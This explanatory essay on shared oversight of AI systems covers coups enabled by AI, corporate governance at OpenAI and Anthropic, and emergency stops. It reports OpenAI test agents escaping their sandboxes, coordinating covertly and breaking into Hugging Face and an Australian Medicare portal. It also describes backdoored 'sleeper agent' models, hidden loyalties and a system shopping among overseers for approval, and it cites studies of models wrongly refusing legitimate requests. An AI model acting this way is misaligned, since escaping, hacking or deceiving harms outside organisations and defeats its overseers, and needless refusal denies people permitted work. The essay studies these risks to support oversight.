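A system with several overseers can influence their decisions without tampering with its off switch. If any one overseer can approve an action, the system can ask each in turn until it finds one optimistic enough to approve it, as in the unilateralist's curse. Requiring every request to go to all the overseers at once, along with any earlier refusals, would make this harder.

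It is safer for the system to obey any stop that meets the group's threshold, and raise its doubts afterwards, than to give more weight to overseers with better records. If the system could decide on its own to discount Member 3's stop because most of Member 3's past stops were false alarms, it would be deciding who oversees it. It could reasonably mention the false alarms to the other members.

There is little institutional guidance either. The 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still lists as open questions who should control an off switch for AI and what the chain of command would be.

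### How current models handle conflicting parties

Most AI models have no built-in way to tell several principals apart. According to the research review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), standard chat formats have one role for human input, "user". Messages from five members reach the model as one user's text, at most with each sender's name attached. Yang and colleagues warn that without an explicit rule for conflicts, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively.

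They tested 26 models on three tasks with several users:

| Task | Example | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | A chief executive halts a project and an engineer asks to continue it | Follow the higher-ranked person and the company's overall goal |
| Access to information | An HR director and an engineer both ask about salaries | Answer only those with permission, even if others claim to have it |
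| Arranging a meeting | Participants reveal their free times bit by bit | Find a time that suits everyone required, without guessing |

On the first task, a model's score falls when it accepts an invalid instruction or refuses a valid one. If four instructions are valid and a model accepts five, including three of the valid ones, it scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or 67 per cent. Yang and colleagues report that leading models often failed to keep stable priorities when users' goals conflicted. Models also revealed more private information as conversations went on. In the meeting task, some settled on a time before they had everyone's answers. The same error could lead an oversight group's system to announce an agreement before Member 5 has replied.

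The scoring is strict and gives no credit for a badly formatted answer, so part of the failure may have little to do with conflict. Yang and colleagues also fixed the correct ranking or rule in advance. They say they tested whether models comply with explicit rules, not how models should weigh principals in general. A model could do well on the first task by always obeying the boss, but that wouldn't help when there is no boss. A newer paper, *Silent Arbitration* (2026), examines conflicting instructions with equal authority.

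Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether a model stays loyal to one principal when dealing with an outsider. In one case, the model sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000 and wants the lower figure kept secret. The buyer, played by another AI model, flatters, pushes and invents deadlines. The model fails if it reveals the minimum, gives in to pressure or hints that the owner is in a hurry. It also fails if it refuses a reasonable request from the owner.

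Li and Shi ran 36 such cases on 13 models under three sets of instructions, with five repetitions. The table shows the average share of runs that an AI judge marked as harmful to the principal.

| Group | Models and share of harmful runs |
|---|---|
| Mostly selective | Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.5%, Mistral Large 11.0%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 12.0%, DeepSeek v3.1 12.3%, Qwen3-32B 16.5%, Claude Opus 18.1%, Llama 3.1 70B 19.2%, Gemini 3 Flash 19.4%, Claude Sonnet 19.5% |
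| In between | GLM-4.6 46.0% |
| Refused too much | GPT-5-mini 53.6%, GPT-5 71.1%, Qwen3.5-27B 75.3% |

The three worst models leaked secrets in only 3 per cent of runs but wrongly refused requests in 67 per cent. The nine best leaked in 12 per cent and wrongly refused in 14 per cent. Written rules on loyalty cut Qwen3-32B's harm rate from 25 to 12 per cent in one set of runs, but didn't help the three models that refused too much. Further training tended to reduce one kind of failure but increase the other.

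The loyalty rules sometimes led the model to mistake its own principal for the outsider, but labelling the messages helped. In 12 cases chosen to provoke this error, the model refused its principal 9 times without labels and 3 times when each message had a label identifying who would read the reply. An oversight group could label every message with the member's name and authority. The software should add the label so that nobody can forge one.

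These results should be treated with some caution. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate on behalf of customers, and an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper. The low figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash varied widely between repetitions and is hard to reconcile with the 14 to 19 per cent reported for its individual sets of instructions. Newer models have replaced several of those tested.

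The test also had a clear insider and outsider. In the electricity group, Member 1 may tell the system in confidence that it would accept a setting of 4, and Member 9 may then ask how far Member 1 would compromise. Both are principals, so the system can't decide what to answer from loyalty alone. The members need to agree on which confidences the system keeps from the others.

The group can test its system before relying on it. It could prepare 100 pairs of contradictory instructions from members of equal rank and give each pair to the system twice, reversing the order of the messages the second time. A system that follows the group's rule would do the same thing both times. If it obeyed the later message in most pairs, the members would know that whoever writes last usually decides. They could then repeat the test with the names swapped, or with one instruction written more forcefully.

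## Keeping one party from taking control

A rule for handling conflicting orders protects the members only if no single member can rewrite it. In the electricity group, Member 1 might rewrite it through its data centre, or Member 7 through its engineers. If an army or a government uses the system, a takeover by one party could be much harder to reverse. The most detailed analysis of that danger concerns coups.

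### Why AI could make coups easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) starts from the premise that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep ministries running and technicians to operate communications. Any of these people can refuse, delay or warn others. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president and sent tanks into the city, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

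Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is under 2 per cent (0.98²⁰⁰). If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent (0.98⁵).

Real officers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most of them want to be on the winning side, and that plotters succeed by making victory look certain. Some coups have therefore needed few active supporters, but they still needed many other people to stand aside, and those people could have changed their minds.

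Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could remove a leader's need for other people's cooperation. One is that a leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement might have a good reason, such as saving money or keeping soldiers out of danger, but the country would lose people who could refuse an illegal order.

A system could also have a *hidden loyalty*, meaning that it appears to serve everyone but secretly favours one person, probably someone senior at the company that built it. Armed forces might adopt such a system after it passed their tests. If the system helped build its successors, it could give them the same loyalty.

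The third danger is exclusive access. If only a few people could use AI that was far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, they could gain power step by step before anyone else caught up, even if they owned no robots at the start.

No one has carried out an AI-enabled coup, but experiments suggest that hidden loyalties are technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. More encouragingly, three of the four teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) found the secret aim that a model had been given. Those three had access to the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only chat with it. All four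 knew there was something to look for, which a real auditor would not.

### Safeguards and objections

Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI can substantially help with a coup. Each of the main ones has a weakness:

| Danger | Proposed safeguards | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Systems loyal to one leader | Require government systems to obey the law, and divide control of them among several officials and suppliers | The leader may control how the rules are written and enforced |
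| Hidden loyalties | Have outsiders audit models and their training, and protect models from tampering by the company's own staff | Auditors need deep access, which the company has to grant |
| Exclusive access | Give several institutions use of the strongest systems, and record how the developer uses them internally | More people could misuse them |

One objection is that the argument assumes AI far more capable than today's. Replacing an army also takes robots, factories and fuel, so people would have years to notice. This objection works well against the first danger but less well against the other two, which depend mainly on software and secrecy.

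AI could also help the defenders. A court or a newspaper with good AI tools might uncover a plot sooner, and rival officials would have systems of their own. Whether this protects a country depends on how large a lead the plotters have, which is why Davidson and colleagues emphasise sharing access so strongly.

Some critics worry more about AI systems seizing power for themselves than about one party using AI to take control. The two dangers overlap, because someone who relied on AI instead of people to take control would have nobody to stop the AI if it turned on them. Auditing AI systems for hidden aims helps against both. Sharing the strongest systems widely could make it harder for one party to take control, but could make an AI takeover more likely if some recipients were careless.

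*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse orders to break important laws, as a human employee is expected to. This safeguard would stop a leader who needed to break the law to take control, but not one who could change the law first.

### The five days at OpenAI

Formal checks on OpenAI failed in November 2023. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Its board could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On 17 November, four of the six directors voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and then resigned from the company.

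Microsoft offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Within five days the board had agreed to Altman's return, and three of those four directors gave up their seats.

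OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for the company without him. Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so the directors might have been left in charge of a company with few staff while their former employees did the same work elsewhere. A map of decisive coalitions based on the written rules would list any four directors, but the staff and Microsoft, the main investor, could together reverse the directors' decision.

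Calling this capture would be too simple, because staff who can defeat a board may also protect a company from a bad one. The directors explained little, and the employees may have had good reasons to distrust their judgement. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

An oversight group needs substitutes ready before it uses a power of removal, just as it does before ending a delegation. Without substitutes, the electricity group might dismiss Member 7's engineers in January and have to take them back on Member 7's terms at the next cold spell.

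When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 per cent of a new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft had about 27 per cent. OpenAI Group is a *public benefit corporation*, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. But at the time of the change, nearly all the same people sat on both boards, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves.

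The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, made its safety duties a condition of the change. Fried, a critic interviewed by Fortune (2026), notes that the Foundation still has a veto on safety and security, but he worries that OpenAI might ask for changes to the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The veto therefore depends partly on officials outside the company refusing to weaken it.

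### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives some control of its business to people with no stake in its profits. They are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body of five. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its shares began trading in November, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts that majority at four of the seven directors.

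The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Any four founders can decide how to cast those votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), which lets them outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters.

The trust could lose its board majority in a dispute with the founders. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but appointing or removing the fourth also requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The filing suggests that the founders will control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one founder, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, will sit on it. If that account is right, the trust can count on only three of the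 seven seats in such a dispute.

A party with the right to appoint most of a board can also lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a writer called loops, describes the board as it stood on 7 October, before the listing. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, so the trust had been without a majority for about five months. The trust had chosen three of the remaining directors, shareholders had chosen the other three, and the chief executive could break ties.

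NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by the lawyers who helped design the trust, describes an arrangement in which a large majority of shareholders could overrule the trustees. The required majority would grow over time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

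Such a failsafe protects shareholders if the five trustees make serious mistakes. But with it, the trust could also lose to the kind of alliance between leaders and staff that defeated OpenAI's board.

The trust has used its power to choose directors, but there seems to be no public case of it removing one or blocking a decision. It may have had no serious disagreement with the company, or the trustees may have avoided a fight they expected to lose. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told reporters that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to HeadTopics.

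### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company can limit what a government does with its AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that later talks failed because Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

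In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government then declared the company a *supply chain risk* under two laws, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Defense Department began removing Claude from its systems, and it can forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the label doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

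Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She found no basis for believing that Anthropic "would actually sabotage its model", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority said the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and the contract allowed. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version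 of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's open and honest restrictions as this kind of risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court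 would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by then.

The department's worry resembles the one the electricity group should have about Member 1, because whoever trains or updates a system can change what it does, whatever the contract says. Anthropic's worry is also familiar, since a customer who can ruin a supplier for refusing a request can remove most of the supplier's limits. A contract that named an independent arbiter might have helped, but only if both sides trusted the arbiter with military secrets.

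### Who should have the final say

The case for letting an elected government decide is that voters can replace it, whereas nobody elected the directors of an AI company. A company that decides which military operations its software will support is making public policy. A commander also needs to know before a battle what the equipment will do. If citizens think the law allows too much surveillance, they can elect legislators to change it, and the new rule will apply to every supplier.

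The risk of giving control to an elected government is that its head is often the person best placed to seize power. Elected leaders have cancelled elections and dissolved parliaments, and a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes means little if the leader also decides what is lawful. The arrangement is safer if the government includes a legislature and courts that can stop the leader.

One reason to divide control among several bodies is that anyone who wants to misuse the system then has to capture more than one of them. Suppose there are three bodies. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being captured in this way, and each independently blocks 10 per cent of legitimate actions.

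| Approval needed | Chance that a captor can act | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body, with no others involved | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A two-of-three rule is better than a single controller on both counts. But the advantage shrinks if one event can capture all three bodies, such as a president appointing all their heads. If such an event has a 5 per cent chance, the chance of one party taking control under the two-of-three rule rises to about 7.7 per cent. Dividing control also takes time and can leave nobody accountable for the outcome. A body may also have a formal veto that it can't enforce, as OpenAI's board found.

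A similar debate concerns whether a country should have one leading AI project or several. A single project can protect its models in one place and has no domestic rival to race against. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) still concludes that centralising is probably a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power. Several projects could check each other, but each would have a reason to cut corners to stay ahead. One project under several overseers might avoid some of the racing, provided the overseers were really independent.

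A third possibility is to have the system refuse to help one party take control. If soldiers and officials protect a country by refusing illegal orders, the AI systems that replace them should be able to refuse too. Otherwise, automation removes a safeguard that no law had to create. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude takes this view and bans Claude from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Its criteria for legitimacy are whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

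However, a system that decides whether its principals are legitimate has taken some control for itself. Suppose two people claim to have won a presidential election, and each has a court ruling in their favour. The system helps to choose the president if it obeys either of them, and it may leave the country undefended if it obeys neither. Someone could also feed it false reports of a coup to make it disobey the real government.

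Even an accurate system could make more mistaken refusals than justified ones. Suppose a military system receives a million orders a year, ten of which would help a coup. If it refuses nine of those ten and wrongly refuses one in every 10,000 lawful orders, it makes about 100 mistaken refusals and nine justified ones.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same decisions, so 200 copies don't provide the protection that 200 officers do. If the model is well designed, every copy refuses and the plot fails, but if someone has secretly retrained it, none will refuse. Whoever trains the system therefore largely decides what counts as "illegitimate", and the Washington ruling shows that a government may reject a supplier for doing so.

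Limiting the system to refusal reduces this problem. A system that declines to help and tells its overseers why has a veto but has not taken command. People can still do the work themselves if they have kept the skills. The veto is easier to accept if several bodies have agreed in advance on a short list of forbidden acts, such as using force to stop an election, because the system then has less to judge.

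Most oversight groups would probably do best to divide control over the system's instructions and its overseers, and to give the system a narrow duty to refuse as a last resort. Refusal can't replace divided control, because a party that controls the system's training can remove that duty.

### Signs of capture an outsider can check

Outsiders can ask who is able to do what, even though they can't read the intentions of a company or a minister. The first three questions in the table matter most, because someone who controls the instructions, the logs and the overseers' jobs can usually hide everything else.

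| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the system's instructions or retrain it? | At least two parties together, and every change is reported to all members | One person can do it alone, or nobody can say who made the last change |
| Who sees the logs? | Every member, with a copy that the host can't alter | Only the host, or the host can delete entries |
| Who can remove the overseers? | A body that the overseers don't supervise | The people they supervise, or nobody fills empty seats |
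| Who can use a version without the usual restrictions? | A short list of named people, whose use others review | Senior staff have unrecorded access |
| Who can rewrite the founding rules, and can outsiders read them? | Several parties, under published rules | Important agreements are secret |
| Could the overseers keep the system safe if its staff walked out? | They have rehearsed it with substitutes | They have never tried |

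One warning sign doesn't prove capture. According to loops, the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust was still secret in early October 2026, but a company can have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping a document private. Still, the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the trust is as independent as the company claims. A change for the worse should cause more concern than a single bad answer, especially if it follows a dispute.

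Written answers can also be wrong, so they are worth testing. The electricity group could ask an auditor to make 20 harmless changes to the system's instructions over a year, using only Member 1's access, and count how many the other members notice. If they notice 12, a real change would have at least a 40 per cent chance of getting past them, and probably more, because someone trying to take control would try to hide it.

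## Stopping a system when several organisations must act

Members who discover that someone has tampered with their system, or that it is doing harm for some other reason, need to stop it. An emergency stop is a chain of six steps. Somebody notices the problem and tells people with authority, who agree to stop the system. Somebody then switches it off, somebody warns others who may be affected, and somebody decides when it can restart. The people who know most at each step are often not the people who can act, as the electricity group shows:

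| Step | Who holds the information | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Member 7's engineers, who watch the forecasts | Member 7, which decides what sets off an alarm |
| Telling | The engineer on duty | The engineer's manager, who decides whether to call the other members |
| Agreeing | Whichever members the manager has reached | Any set of members large enough to order a stop |
| Stopping | Member 1, which knows where every copy runs | Member 1, which runs the data centre |
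| Warning others | Member 7, which understands the fault | Member 3, which makes public announcements |
| Restarting | Member 7's engineers, who know what they have repaired | The members, by vote |

Suppose the group takes 20 minutes to notice a fault, 40 to reach enough members, 60 to agree and 10 to switch the system off, for a total of 130 minutes. If the duty member can order a stop at once and the others vote afterwards, the two middle steps might take 15 minutes instead of 100, reducing the total to 45. This works only if Member 1's staff obey the duty member without calling their own manager first.

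### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran AI agents in isolated test environments with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

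| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
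| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
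| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

OpenAI had noticed the problem more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. This happened within one company that held both the information and the power to stop the tests, so a group of five organisations should expect more difficulty getting information to the people who need it.

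On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents were misusing an internal service, but the tests continued because nobody thought a stop was necessary. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The events of 19 July suggest how much this rule could help. The alert came at 12:03 (UTC), and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Agents gained access to stored passwords and keys at 14:43 and took control of an underlying machine at 15:59. If staff had classed the alert as severe, a pause at 12:33 would probably have prevented both.

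Stopping the tests didn't stop every copy of the models. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but it found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. Before an emergency, a group whose system runs in several places needs a list of every copy, including those that hardly anyone uses.

Hugging Face had a different part of the information and a different power. It removed the intruders from its own systems but couldn't stop the agents at their source. It reported the attack to the police without knowing which model was involved. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, and OpenAI had files containing Hugging Face's passwords. The companies put these facts together on 20 July, three days after OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. They might have found the connection sooner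 if that first conversation had covered the attack, depending on when Hugging Face found the server's name.

Restarting was the weakest step. OpenAI resumed the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the internal service. It had closed the route they were known to have used, and rebuilding the service had wiped their messages, but nobody had established why the agents were cooperating or whether they could get out another way. The agents were back on the internet within a day.

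OpenAI handled an earlier restart more carefully. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the company had suspended internal use of a model built for long tasks because it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI studied the failures and added new tests before restoring limited access. Before any restart, an oversight group could require someone to show that a new test would have caught the problem. However, OpenAI judged its own repairs. It has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, but both decisions remain inside the company.

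The outside review of the July breach was also limited. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed warnings in May and June and everything OpenAI did after the attack. A group should let reviewers choose the period they study.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent read non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

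| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record until OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's security team saw it | About 36 hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline on 15 September | 4 days |
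| From then until the Prime Minister's office heard, on 19 September | 4 days |

The portal went offline about 88 days after the breach. About 60 per cent of that time passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, a third while OpenAI knew and the government didn't, and 6 per cent after the email arrived. Faster work at Services Australia could therefore have saved five days at most.

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search through billions of past runs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that after finding the breach, the company wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia could have closed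 the portal at any time but knew of no reason to.

OpenAI also sent the message to the wrong place, a public address for security tips that the agency's team checked once a day. Kwon said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The agency, too, focused on the technical problem. When its security chief was asked on 19 September whether Australia's AI Safety Institute knew, he replied that his team had concentrated on checking and repairing the system.

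The victim can also have reasons to delay a public warning. On 18 September, the same official wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The Prime Minister announced the breach later that month. Waiting gives an agency time to repair a flaw before others can exploit it, but in the meantime other organisations with similar portals can't check theirs for the same flaw. Hugging Face instead published what it knew within days, including advice to its users to replace their access keys.

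OpenAI has been slow to disclose other cases. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed that its agents had attacked a wiki only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The company argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies those affected before it has all the facts and monitors training runs in real time. OpenAI had told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the company was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 and had already notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

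Under a 48-hour reporting rule, with the clock starting when OpenAI recorded the breach, Australia would have learned of it by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. The rule wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded it. A group that wants to stop systems faster therefore needs a reporting deadline and also money for monitoring, so that breaches are noticed sooner.

### Pausing when rivals may not

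The two cases concern stopping a particular activity after something has gone wrong. Pausing the development of more powerful models is a different problem, because a developer may be willing to stop only if its rivals do too. Suppose a developer will pause only if four others do, and each of the four is 90 per cent likely to pause, independently of the rest. The chance that all four pause is 66 per cent (0.9⁴).

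| How likely each rival is to pause | All four pause | At least three of the four pause |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 82% |
| 90% | 66% | 95% |
| 97% | 89% | 99.5% |

A developer that accepts one holdout is much more likely to pause, but the holdout may then take the lead.

The odds matter most if the developer has to commit first. Suppose it has four rivals, and it gains 10 if everyone pauses but loses 20 if any rival carries on. Committing is worthwhile only if the chance that all four rivals pause is above two thirds, so rivals who are each 90 per cent likely to pause are not quite reliable enough. If each of the five waits for the other four, nobody pauses, even if they all want to. They would need an agreement that binds everyone from the same date.

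Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The calculation helps explain the change. A developer with a 90-day lead that pauses alone for two weeks gives up about a sixth of that lead, while one with a one-week lead falls behind. The condition makes sense for one company, but it would be a poor rule for the whole industry because at most one company could meet it at any time, and in a close race none would.

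In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed steps towards a joint slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". However, according to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

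Evaluators inside each company could make it easier for companies to agree to a later pause, because they could confirm that a rival had stopped. If this raised each of four rivals' chance of pausing from 90 to 97 per cent, the chance that all four would pause would rise from 66 to 89 per cent. But evaluators can report only what the company lets them see. Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law unless a government permits it.

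Companies have also paused without waiting for rivals:

- In August, OpenAI suspended *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for release. The suspension lasted two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*.
- Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
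- After an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause nearly all other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters later reported that it had shelved the release of a model planned for October.

These pauses show that the risk of another incident can outweigh the fear of falling behind. But they were all limited in time or scope, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. They are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year to reduce a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

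### What governments can compel

A government can solve part of the problem by requiring every company in its territory to stop at once. Few of the existing arrangements go that far:

| Arrangement | What it does for information | What it does for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | The Commission can demand documents and test models | It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
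| Australia's planned regulator | Companies would have to report incidents quickly and accept independent checks | It could impose significant penalties |
| White House accord | Companies promise to use an external auditor | Nothing that a court could enforce |
| Dialogue between the US and China | The two governments have a channel for AI incidents | Neither can give orders to the other's companies |

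The Commission has had its powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the Act, a company that ignores its requests risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so the Commission might have had little authority over it. A recall in Europe also might not stop a company from running the model elsewhere.

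Even where the Act applies, enforcement may be slow. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that national authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and argue that agents make it harder to tell which authority is responsible, which could delay intervention. They also expect regulators who check only periodically to be poorly equipped to step in while an agent is acting. The Medicare agent got into the portal between about four and five in the morning, faster than any authority could have opened a case. Regulators' powers under the Act are more useful for deciding on a restart or recall than for the first hour of an emergency.

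Australia is further from having powers of this kind. On 10 November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly". One recommendation suggests a new offence for companies that develop a harmful model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a cautiously worded recommendation that the government "consider" making incident reporting mandatory and setting a deadline. The review has not been published, so outsiders can't check what it found about the government's delays.

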